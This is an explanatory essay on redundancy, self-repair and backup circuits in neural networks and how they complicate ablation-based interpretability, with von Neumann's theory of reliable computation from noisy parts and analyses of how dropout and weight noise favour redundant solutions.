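# Fault tolerance, redundant circuits and the interpretation of neural networks

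## What redundancy is and why it matters for reading a network

Fault tolerance is a machine's ability to keep giving correct outputs when some of its parts fail or are noisy. It usually comes from redundancy, which means carrying the same information or function in more parts than a noise-free system would need. For example, someone who sends a message three times over a bad line can lose one copy and still get it through.

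Artificial neural networks have many small parts, and the people who train them often add noise on purpose. The best-known method is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations (the numbers that the network's units pass on) to zero at each training step and is turned off once training ends. Another method randomly perturbs the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network that has to reach the right answer despite this noise might learn to do some of its work redundantly. That would matter to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts. Their standard experiment is to remove a part and see what goes wrong, but removing an important part from a redundant network may have very little effect.

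### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The transformer computes these scores through a series of layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of several parallel attention heads, each of which moves information from some positions in the text to others. The MLP consists of neurons and processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

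For each position in the text the network keeps a running sum, a long list of numbers, and each layer reads this sum and adds its own output to it. The running sum is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind, write the work of one layer as

z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds. After the last layer the network rescales the sum to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and converts it into logits.

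Because the final state is a sum, a researcher can split it into individual contributions. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) call anything that adds its output to the residual stream a component, such as an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer or a neuron. More generally, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses.

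A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. A well-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

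### Finding a component's role by removing it

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run with a value that lacks the information of interest. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps because later components depend on a certain average level of input. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference inputs and removes what varies, so if a head outputs names, its replaced output still indicates that a name is coming, but no longer which one.

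Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the reasoning behind ablation with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". A researcher who doesn't know this ablates the components one at a time. Ablating the head lowers the logit of "Prize" because the neuron no longer receives information about "Nobel". Ablating the neuron also lowers it, and no other ablation has any effect. The researcher concludes that the head and the neuron together produce the completion, which is correct in this case.

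A drop in performance after ablation shows that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching gives more specific evidence by copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and about a landmark's location, so a shift suggests that the component carries information about which landmark is named. Zeroing the same component might have disrupted the output because it handled English, landmark locations in general, or the particular landmark.

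Patching can run in two directions. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying them the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The results can differ, as with the head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, which is necessary but not sufficient. When the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the head alone has no effect because the neuron also needs "Peace".

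A component can influence the output directly, by raising the logit of a token, or indirectly, by supplying information that later components use. Its direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher alters that component and holds all the others at their values from the intact run. Its total effect is the change when later components are allowed to change in response, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit has almost no direct effect on "Prize" but a large total effect, all of it through the neuron.

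McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most of the prompts and layers they tested. This is surprising because an ablation also deprives later components of input, which should make the total effect at least as large. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but whose ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the network make up the other 0.3. Researchers use the term self-repair for a later change in the network that makes the output fall by less than the lost direct effect.

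### Four kinds of redundancy

If the "Nobel Peace" model had a second head that also copied "Nobel", and the neuron responded fully to either copy, ablating either head alone would change nothing. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would rule out both, although ablating them together would wreck the completion. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation, known as overdetermination, in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

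Researchers also use the word redundancy for arrangements that behave quite differently from this one. The simplest is a set of identical copies whose outputs add up. Biologists sometimes reserve the word for identical parts with identical functions, as *Degeneracy* (2009) does, and use "degeneracy" for parts whose functions overlap only under some conditions. If ten equal copies each supply a tenth of a signal, ablating one has a small effect that matches its contribution. But if the next component saturates, so that nine copies drive it as hard as ten, ablating one shows no effect. Mueller expects that simultaneous causes in neural networks will often add, which leaves each of them discoverable, and knew in 2024 of no demonstrated case of true overdetermination in a large language model. Measuring how much information a neuron carries doesn't show whether the network needs it either. *Understanding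 Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that two neurons with identical outputs both score highly, yet the network could manage with one of them if its outgoing weights were larger.

Information can also be spread across many units, no two of them alike, in a pattern that later layers can still read when a few units are missing. Ablating any single unit would then have almost no effect, even though every unit is in use. Damage would appear only as the researcher removed a sizeable share of the units.

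A backup component matters little in the intact model but more once another component is removed. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads copy the correct name after a researcher ablates the heads that normally do so. Ablating a backup alone has no visible effect, and ablating the component it covers for has a smaller effect than that component's actual contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that uses only measurements of single components in the intact model. The difference appears only after the primary component is removed. Whether a component is a backup also depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on other kinds of text even when nothing has been ablated.

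Lastly, a network may contain several circuits for one behaviour, all available in normal operation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, extracted two subnetworks from GPT-2 that each perform the IOI task perfectly and share only 4.1% of their combined connections. A single ablation in one circuit would leave the other able to do the task, and the result would not show that a second circuit existed. Chen and colleagues distinguish these coexisting circuits from backup behaviour, which appears only after damage.

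Ablating components together gives more information than ablating them singly, but the result needs careful interpretation. When two parts can stand in for each other, removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Gong and colleagues found that removing the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small together with their backups did 1.9 times the summed damage of the individual removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, and also calls it redundancy. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the summed effect of the separate ablations, and ablating three had 0.59 times. This shows that the features' effects overlap, but not that one feature could replace another, because features that act in sequence without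 backups would give the same pattern. Ablating one would already break the sequence, so ablating a second would do no further harm.

### The hypothesis as three claims

The suspicion that noise in training makes circuits hard to read combines three claims:

1. A machine with noisy parts can compute reliably only if it does some of its work redundantly.
2. Noise in training pushes neural networks towards redundant solutions.
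3. The redundancy that results misleads researchers who make claims about circuits.

The claim that a machine with noisy elements needs redundancy is mathematical, and the theory behind it goes back to John von Neumann. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) summarizes his result as showing that a machine can systematically counteract a bounded level of noise in its elements. Establishing the claim also requires showing that no such machine can work reliably without redundancy, and estimating roughly how much redundancy it needs.

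A theorem about which machines are reliable does not show whether training will produce one. When Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small, they suggested that dropout had optimised the model to withstand faulty parts, but they did not test this hypothesis. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) reviews earlier findings that neural networks do not always tolerate the loss of units, and that they need an appropriate training scheme to ensure that they do. These findings are compatible with training noise helping, but they are a reason not to assume that a large network is redundant merely because it has many parts.

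Redundancy undermines some circuit-level claims more than others. As a bad case, Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. A researcher who finds one circuit can show that it reproduces the behaviour (faithfulness), but the account fails on completeness because it leaves out components that the model also uses. Rushing and Nanda counter that circuit analysis mostly has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. An important head that loses half its apparent effect to self-repair will still stand out. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda note that when backups restore around 70% of a lost effect, the remaining 30% is usually visible. The risk of missing a component is greater when its importance is borderline or the repair is nearly complete.

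Some of these claims could also be true while others are false. In theory, any noisy machine could need redundancy to be reliable, even if ordinary training produces brittle networks. Training noise could produce many redundant copies whose effects add up, which single ablations would still detect. A network could also acquire backups for reasons unrelated to noise. Ablations would then be just as misleading, but removing dropout from training would not help.

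### Redundancy as a by-product

On a rival view, much of the apparent redundancy in these experiments is a by-product of other features of the network and involves no spare parts. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, so the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x. This is self-repair of 0.7x by the definition above, even though no other component has taken over the lost function.

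Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such an opposing component a counterweight, and argue that self-repair in general occurs when ablation releases opposition that was already there. Their evidence comes from one true/false task in four language models and from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so it is uncertain how far the explanation generalises. Rushing and Nanda make a narrower claim, tracing part of self-repair to the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream after an ablation. They warn that other instances may also be side effects of forcing a model into internal states that no real input would produce.

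The two views lead to different readings of the same small drop. If a backup has compensated for the ablation, the drop understates what the ablated component does in the intact model. If a counterweight has weakened in response, the drop accurately measures the component's net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it. The by-product view also gives no reason to expect self-repair to depend on training noise. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it might have produced more of it.

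## Reliable computation from unreliable parts: what the theory proves

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann asked how reliable a machine can be when each of its parts sometimes fails. The work began as five lectures and appeared in print in 1956. Its machines consist of gates, each of which takes a few yes/no inputs and produces one yes/no output. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, less than 1/2, independently of the other gates.

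A single gate produces the machine's final output, so the machine errs at least as often as that gate. Reliability therefore means keeping the error probability below some fixed level under 1/2, however long the computation. This is hard because errors build up from one gate to the next. If a gate fails with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability at most η, its output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η, and that output is then an input to the next gate.

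### Majority voting with an imperfect voter

Von Neumann's remedy was to run several copies of a computation and take the majority answer. Suppose three copies err independently, each with probability η. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three do, which has probability η³, for a total of 3η² − 2η³. If η is 0.01, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.0003, provided the voter never fails.

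In a machine made entirely of unreliable parts, however, the voter is also a gate that fails with probability ε. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two cases gives the error probability after one vote:

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε = 0.01 and copies that also err with probability 0.01, η′ is about 0.0103, slightly worse than a single copy. Voting cannot make the output more reliable than the voter, but it can stop larger error probabilities from growing. If the copies start with an error probability of 0.1, repeated rounds of voting reduce it to 0.037, then 0.014, then 0.0106, until it settles at about 0.0103.

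To find where the error settles in general, von Neumann set η′ equal to η. One solution is always η = 1/2, at which the output is no better than a coin toss. The others are

η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

and they exist as separate real numbers only if ε is below 1/6. In that case any starting error under 1/2 moves towards the smaller solution, which is about 0.107 for ε = 0.08. If ε is 1/6 or more, every starting error drifts to 1/2. With ε = 0.2, for example, an error of 0.1 grows to 0.22, then 0.27, then 0.31, and repeated voting eventually destroys the signal.

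The number 1/6 comes from two opposing effects. When the copies are only slightly better than chance, a perfect three-way vote multiplies that advantage by 1.5. The voter's noise then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which means ε < 1/6.

A complete machine has to meet a stricter condition. Voting works when the voter's three inputs are supposed to be identical, but the gates that do the computing have different inputs, so their errors can add up. Von Neumann alternated computing gates with voting gates and found that this construction controls errors only if ε is below 0.0073. Each further step in the longest chain of gates also triples the size of the machine. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates, a factor von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

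A second construction, multiplexing, needs far fewer components. Each signal is carried by a bundle of N lines, and it counts as "yes" if at least 93% of them are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Many gates in parallel perform each operation on the bundles. A restoring stage then shuffles the lines and recombines them in small groups, which pushes the bundle back towards having all or none of its lines active. Von Neumann worked this out for NAND gates, which output "no" only when both inputs are "yes" and can be combined to build any logical function. The method requires ε below 0.0107. For ε = 0.005, a multiplexed operation fails with a probability of about 3% with 1,000 lines, but below 10⁻¹⁸ with 20,000. To average eight hours between errors, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines.

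This was impractical in 1952, but it established how the required redundancy grows with the length of the computation. The failure probability falls exponentially with bundle size, so a much longer computation needs only slightly larger bundles.

### How much noise is too much

Von Neumann showed that voting fails when three-input gates have an error rate of 1/6 or more, but this left open whether another method might succeed. Evans and Schulman (2003) recount the answer in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. In 1991 Hajek and Weller proved that no method works at or above 1/6 for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Below 1/6, formulas can reliably compute every Boolean function (a function from yes/no inputs to a yes/no output).

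Evans and Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The threshold is

ε = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It equals 1/6 for three inputs, about 0.23 for five and about 0.27 for seven, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows. The proof follows a single input bit through the formula. At or above the threshold, each layer of gates loses some of the information about that bit, whichever functions the gates compute, and after enough layers almost none is left. More recently, Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, carried von Neumann's own analysis over to majority gates of any order.

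The threshold also depends on the type of gate, so no single critical noise level applies to all machines. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) proves that it is (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886, for formulas built from two-input NAND gates. For general circuits, which can use one gate's output in several places, Evans and Schulman report only that reliable computation is impossible when ε is at least 1/2 − 1/(2√k). That bound is about 0.21 for three-input gates, so these results don't settle whether such circuits can compute reliably when ε is between 0.17 and 0.21. The threshold rises with k, which matters for neural networks because their units often have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

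### How much redundancy is necessary

Reliable computation is possible when noise is below the threshold, but that does not show that the machine must be redundant. Dobrushin and Ortyukov stated in 1977 that redundancy is necessary. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found that their proof relied on a false lemma and gave a new proof.

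Their theorem is about parity, the function that indicates whether the number of 1s among n input bits is odd. Without noise, n − 1 two-input gates are enough to compute it. With noise, the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to n ln n, under these conditions:

- The gates come from a fixed finite set from which one can build any Boolean function, so there is a largest number of inputs per gate, k.
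- Each gate flips its output with the same fixed probability ε, between 0 and 1/2, independently of the others.
- On every possible input, the network errs with probability at most p, where p is fixed and below 1/2.

The proof begins by moving some of the noise from the gates to the wires. A gate that fails with probability ε is statistically equivalent to a slightly better gate whose input wires each flip their signal with probability δ = ε/k. Now suppose that an input bit enters the network over m wires. With probability δᵐ all of them flip, and the rest of the network cannot recover the bit. For many functions one lost bit would seldom matter, but it always reverses the parity. With n bits, the expected number of lost bits is about nδᵐ, so m has to grow with the logarithm of n to keep this number small. More exactly, the average number of wires per input bit must be at least

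[ln(2n) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2p))] / ln(k/ε)

For two-input gates that fail 1% of the time and a permitted error of 10%, the theorem requires 1.7 wires per bit for a thousand input bits and 3.0 for a million, compared with one in a noise-free network. Redundancy is therefore unavoidable for parity, though the amount the theorem requires grows very slowly with the number of input bits.

Gál (1991) extended the result to other functions using their sensitivity. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits, in any one input, that would each change the output if flipped alone. Parity of n bits has sensitivity n, and a majority vote among n bits has about n/2. Gál proved that when gates fail independently with a fixed positive probability, computing a function with sensitivity s reliably takes at least on the order of s log s gates. The bound still holds if s instead counts non-overlapping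 groups of bits, each of which changes the output when the whole group is flipped.

This lower bound is on the total number of gates, so it implies extra gates only if the noise-free circuit is smaller than the bound. Suppose a function of n bits already takes n² gates without noise. Its sensitivity is at most n, so the theorem requires at most about n log n gates and implies no extra ones. Pippenger showed in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) that almost all Boolean functions need at most a constant factor more gates with noise than without. A logarithmic factor is enough for every function.

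Small machines may not need any redundancy. A circuit of ten gates that each fail one time in a thousand gives a wrong answer at most 1% of the time. The claim that noisy machines must be redundant is correct for large computations of functions that are sensitive to many of their inputs, but not for every machine.

### A neural network that tolerates noisy neurons

An artificial neuron outputs a number, which noise can replace or shift slightly. In *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to neurons with two kinds of fault: a connection fails with probability p and delivers a zero, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts every neuron's output. They prove that if p and σ are below certain positive thresholds, a network of such neurons can simulate any Boolean formula with arbitrarily small error.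 The number of neurons per gate grows only as a power of the logarithm of the formula's size divided by the permitted error.

Von Neumann's method needs little change to handle failed connections. Zlokapa and colleagues replace each neuron with a group of copies and take the median of three values instead of a majority vote, because the signals are numbers. The neurons that compute the median are faulty too, but repeating the replacement at several levels suppresses errors as long as p is below about 3.72%, a figure from simulations.

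Gaussian noise is harder to remove because it makes every copy slightly wrong. Averaging R copies reduces the noise only from σ to σ/√R, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many neurons. This growth is much faster than the logarithmic growth in the theorem.

The solution uses a code found in the brains of mammals, where grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Different groups of cells have different spacings. Mathematically, the code represents a number x by its position within repeating intervals of several lengths. For an interval of length λ, this position, or phase, is the fractional part of x/λ. With lengths 5, 7 and 9, for instance, the number 23 has phases of about 0.60, 0.29 and 0.56. The first phase alone fits 3, 8, 13 and so on, but all three together identify one whole number among 315. The network uses only a small part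 of the available range, so most combinations of phases represent no permitted value, and a combination that noise has slightly altered is still closest to the correct one.

To decode, the network compares the noisy phases φ with those of every permitted value x by computing

Σ cos(2π(x/λ − φ))

over all M phases. For the correct value the terms are each close to 1 without noise, so they add up to about M. For a wrong value they mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of around √M. Adding phases therefore separates the right answer from the wrong ones more and more clearly. Noise shrinks the sum for the right answer but leaves it in proportion to M.

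Each neuron of the original network becomes a block of noisy neurons with three stages. The first applies the original neuron's weights directly to the phases. The second decodes the result, with one unit for each permitted value. The third applies the original neuron's activation function, the rule that turns its summed input into its output, and encodes the result in phases again. The number of phases needed is roughly proportional to e^(βσ²) log(1/error), where β is a constant that does not depend on the noise. By this analysis, the network can tolerate Gaussian noise of any strength if there is no other kind of noise, but the number of phases needed rises steeply with σ.

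When connections also fail, there is a threshold. Zlokapa and colleagues built a NAND gate from the code and looked for the noise levels at which it fails less than 8.86% of the time. Below that failure rate, Evans and Pippenger's theorem guarantees that further redundancy can remove the remaining errors. In simulations with 10 phases, each stored in 3,000 copies, the boundary lay at about σ = 1.4 and p = 0.7. Estimates for biological neurons, around 0.5 for both, fall within it. The 70% tolerance is higher than the earlier figure of 3.72% because here the 3,000 copies average out most of the noise before decoding starts. A better design might tolerate more than this one, and these figures don't show whether the brain computes this way.

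### How much damage failures do to a given network

In *When Neurons Fail* (2017), El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui study what happens when neurons in an existing network fail. By their standard, a network that approximates a function to within a certain error tolerates a given number of failures only if it stays within that error whichever neurons fail. A crashed neuron outputs zero, while a "Byzantine" neuron can output anything. If neurons can send unlimited values, no network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron, because one in the last layer can overwhelm the rest of the output.

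Worst-case failures are difficult for logic circuits too, since an adversary could break the output gate. Gál relaxed the task in *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*. An adversary may break a small fraction of the gates at every level, but the circuit is allowed some mistakes on inputs close to a change in the function's value. Gál showed that under these rules, efficient circuits exist for all functions that depend only on how many of their inputs are 1.

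Assuming that crashes are random allows a more useful estimate. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the best and worst cases with two simple networks. Each has n inputs, all equal to 1, and each input fails with a small probability p. If the output is the average of the inputs, crashes lower it by p on average, with a variance of about p/n. If the output copies the first input and ignores the others, the average loss is still p, but the variance stays at about p because adding inputs doesn't reduce it.

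For a layer of n neurons in a larger network, let ξᵢ stand for the extent to which neuron i has failed, from 0 to 1, and let y be the output. To a first approximation, the error Δ in the output has

mean = p Σ ∂y/∂ξᵢ  and  variance = p Σ (∂y/∂ξᵢ)²

If the network spreads its work evenly, each neuron's influence is about 1/n. Widening the layer then makes the damage more predictable but no smaller on average, because the variance falls as 1/n while the mean stays the same. After training, however, the network is near a minimum of its loss, so small changes in opposite directions roughly cancel, and the average extra loss over all the training inputs is close to zero.

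The estimate assumes crash probabilities of around one in a thousand or less, layers of at least about a hundred neurons, and a smooth network in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things. The approximation fails for networks with ReLU activations, a common type that outputs zero for any negative input. El-Mhamdi and colleagues confirmed the 1/n decline in networks that recognise handwritten digits, but they had trained these networks with extra terms that reward smoothness.

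Taking the median output of R copies of the whole network can reduce the risk further. If each copy exceeds the permitted error with probability below 1/3, the chance that the median exceeds it falls exponentially with R.

### From noisy machines to trained networks

The gates and neurons in these theorems are noisy whenever the machine runs, whereas dropout is switched off after training. A finished network on ordinary hardware has almost no failures to tolerate, so no theorem about noisy operation requires it to be redundant. Dropout may still leave the network tolerant of failures, because the weights had to work while dropout was on and don't change when it is turned off. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested this by training small digit-recognition networks with dropout rates between 0 and 6%, then letting 5% of the first-layer neurons crash during use. Networks trained with a dropout rate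 close to the crash rate withstood the crashes better.

Even during training, the lower bounds may require very little redundancy. They apply to gates whose failures flip yes/no signals, and they weaken as the number of inputs per gate grows. Consider computing the parity of 1,000 bits with a permitted error of 10%, using gates that have 1,000 inputs each and fail 10% of the time. The formula of Pippenger and colleagues then gives a minimum of just under one wire per bit, which means no redundancy is required. A separate argument, which treats a dropout layer as a noisy channel with limited capacity, does not depend on these gate counts.

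The theorems also leave open whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, will find a reliable design or a fragile one. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, trained the same image-recognition architecture with and without a penalty on large weights. When 60% of the nodes output zero, the network trained with the penalty was still 93% accurate, compared with 69% for the other. Since both networks had the same number of parts, the difference in tolerance came from the training.

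Information can be stored redundantly without separate copies. Protecting two bits against the loss of either takes four bits if each is stored twice. Storing the two bits and their parity takes only three, since any two of these determine the third, and none of the three is a duplicate or a spare. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy between codes of this kind in quantum computers and the way groups of neurons share information. The paper supports the analogy with simplified simulations and does not prove that brains or artificial networks use such codes.

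The grid code spreads information across many units, so ablating any single unit would reveal little. Losing one of M phases reduces the decoder's sum for the correct value from about M to about M − 1, which is still far above the sums for the wrong values when M is large.

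## Whether training should find redundant solutions: the mathematical arguments

Reliable designs exist, but gradient descent will find one only if something in training favours it. Training would favour redundancy most directly if redundancy lowered the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. When noise disturbs the network at every step, training minimises the loss averaged over the noise. For squared error, if the noise leaves the average output unchanged, this average is the loss without noise plus the variance that the noise adds to the output. A redundant design then has an advantage if it reduces this variance by more than it raises the rest of the loss.

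### Splitting one unit into copies

A linear hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a contributes awx to the network's output when its input is x. Replacing it with k copies that have weights w/√k and a/√k leaves the output unchanged, because each copy contributes awx/k. The same split works for ReLU units, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

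Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The original unit adds a² + w² to this sum. The copies add

k(a²/k + w²/k) = a² + w²

so weight decay gives no reason to prefer either design.

Dropout does. The usual version keeps each unit with probability q and divides the surviving activations by q, which leaves the average output unchanged. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, write this as multiplying each unit's output by 1 + η, where η is random with mean zero and variance (1 − q)/q. A single unit therefore adds a variance of (awx)²(1 − q)/q to the output. Each of the k copies contributes only awx/k, and dropout removes them independently, so their variances add up to

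k · (awx/k)² · (1 − q)/q = (awx)²(1 − q)/(qk)

Splitting the unit into k copies divides the variance by k without increasing the weight decay penalty. This reduction in variance assumes that the copies fail independently. If dropout always removed them together, the variance would be the same as for one unit.

Weight noise can have a different effect. Suppose that training adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The output variance from a single unit is then σ²(a² + w²)x² + σ⁴x², and from k copies it is

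σ²(a² + w²)x² + kσ⁴x²

The σ² term dominates when the noise is small. It contains the same sum of squares as weight decay and does not change with k, whereas the σ⁴ term grows with k.

Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, found the same two terms in complete linear networks with one hidden layer. Their σ² term is a form of weight decay scaled by the size of the data. Their σ⁴ term is proportional to the number of hidden units, so it grows without limit as the network widens. Perturbing one randomly chosen layer at a time removes the σ⁴ term, and additive noise then has no effect on whether training favours one unit or several copies. Even when present, the σ⁴ term does not discourage splitting in a linear network of fixed width, because the noise also disturbs idle units.

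Splitting helps again if the noise is instead proportional to each weight. Multiplying every weight by 1 + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, gives a variance of (awx)²(2σ² + σ⁴)/k.

For example, if a = w = 2 and x = 1, the unit contributes 4. Four copies with weights of 1 contribute 1 each, and the weight-decay sum is 8 in both designs.

| Noise in training | Variance with one unit | Variance with four copies |
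|---|---|---|
| Dropout, half of the units removed | 16 | 4 |
| Additive weight noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.0801 | 0.0804 |
| Proportional weight noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.3216 | 0.0804 |

The difference comes from how the noise scales. Dropout and proportional noise shrink along with each copy's contribution, so dividing the work among independent copies averages the noise out. Additive noise is equally large on small and large weights, so the extra noisy weights cancel the benefit of averaging. Even in this simplest case, therefore, only some kinds of training noise lead to redundancy.

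### From one unit to a whole layer

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, extend the calculation to a linear network with a hidden layer of r units, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. They show that training with dropout minimises

prediction error + ((1 − q)/q) · Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is the list of weights coming into hidden unit i, uᵢ is the list of weights going out of it, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. The product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the unit's strength, and corresponds to the size of a·w in the example above.

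The penalty sums the squared strengths, so for a given total strength it is smallest when all the strengths are equal. Two units with strengths 3 and 1 have squares that sum to 10, while two units of strength 2 give 8. Mianjy and colleagues prove that every hidden unit has the same strength at any global optimum. At such an optimum, the penalty is (1 − q)/q times the squared total strength, divided by r, so it falls with width just as the variance in the splitting example falls with k.

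Training also seems able to reach these solutions. For networks whose incoming and outgoing weights are the same, Mianjy and colleagues prove that the hidden units have equal strengths at every local minimum, however low the dropout rate. In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, the strengths became equal quickly, and faster at higher dropout rates.

Units of equal strength are not necessarily copies of each other, but dropout can make them copies. Suppose that a network with two hidden units has to learn two independent input-output patterns, one of strength 3 and one of strength 0.5, and that dropout removes half of the units at each step. According to the formula for the optimum, the network should ignore the weaker pattern, learn the stronger one at a reduced strength of 2, and give each hidden unit half of it. The two units are then exact copies, and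 they use capacity that could have gone to the second pattern.

If the patterns have strengths 3 and 2, the optimum keeps both, at strengths of 1.75 and 0.75. The two hidden units can then be equally strong only if each carries half of both patterns, along with some interference that the other unit cancels. Ablating one unit would halve both patterns and leave the remaining unit's interference uncancelled. This is a small distributed code, in which neither unit is a copy or a spare and neither belongs to a single pattern. The outcome dropout produces therefore depends on how many things the layer has to represent and how important each one is.

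A linear theory can't describe units that respond to different features in a nonlinear way. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives exact equations for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same type. Without dropout, learning first reaches a plateau on which every hidden unit responds equally to all of the teacher's units. The plateau is unstable, so each hidden unit eventually specialises in one teacher unit. Above a critical dropout rate, the plateau becomes stable and the units never specialise. The paper shows this for networks with as many hidden units as the teacher, in the limit of small learning rates, where all the hidden units on the plateau are identical.

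As in the linear example, strong dropout produces copies and loses detail. This can still be worthwhile when the training labels are noisy. At a high level of label noise, a network that dropped 30% of its units and never specialised made smaller errors than one that dropped 4% and did specialise. Part of the benefit comes from averaging. Hidden units that all train on the same examples pick up similar random errors. Dropout makes them train together only some of the time, so their errors are less alike and partly cancel in the output. However, Mori and Mignacco hold the outgoing weights fixed, so their network cannot divide the work as the splitting example assumes.

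This pressure may be weak in very wide networks, because their work is already divided. As with random crashes, the variance from dropout falls as 1/n when n units share the work evenly. With 4,000 units and a dropout rate of 10%, it is about 0.00003 times the average squared activation. Chizat and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite width, the dropout penalty influences training only if the learning rate and the fraction of units kept are both of order 1/n. They consider such learning rates impractically small.

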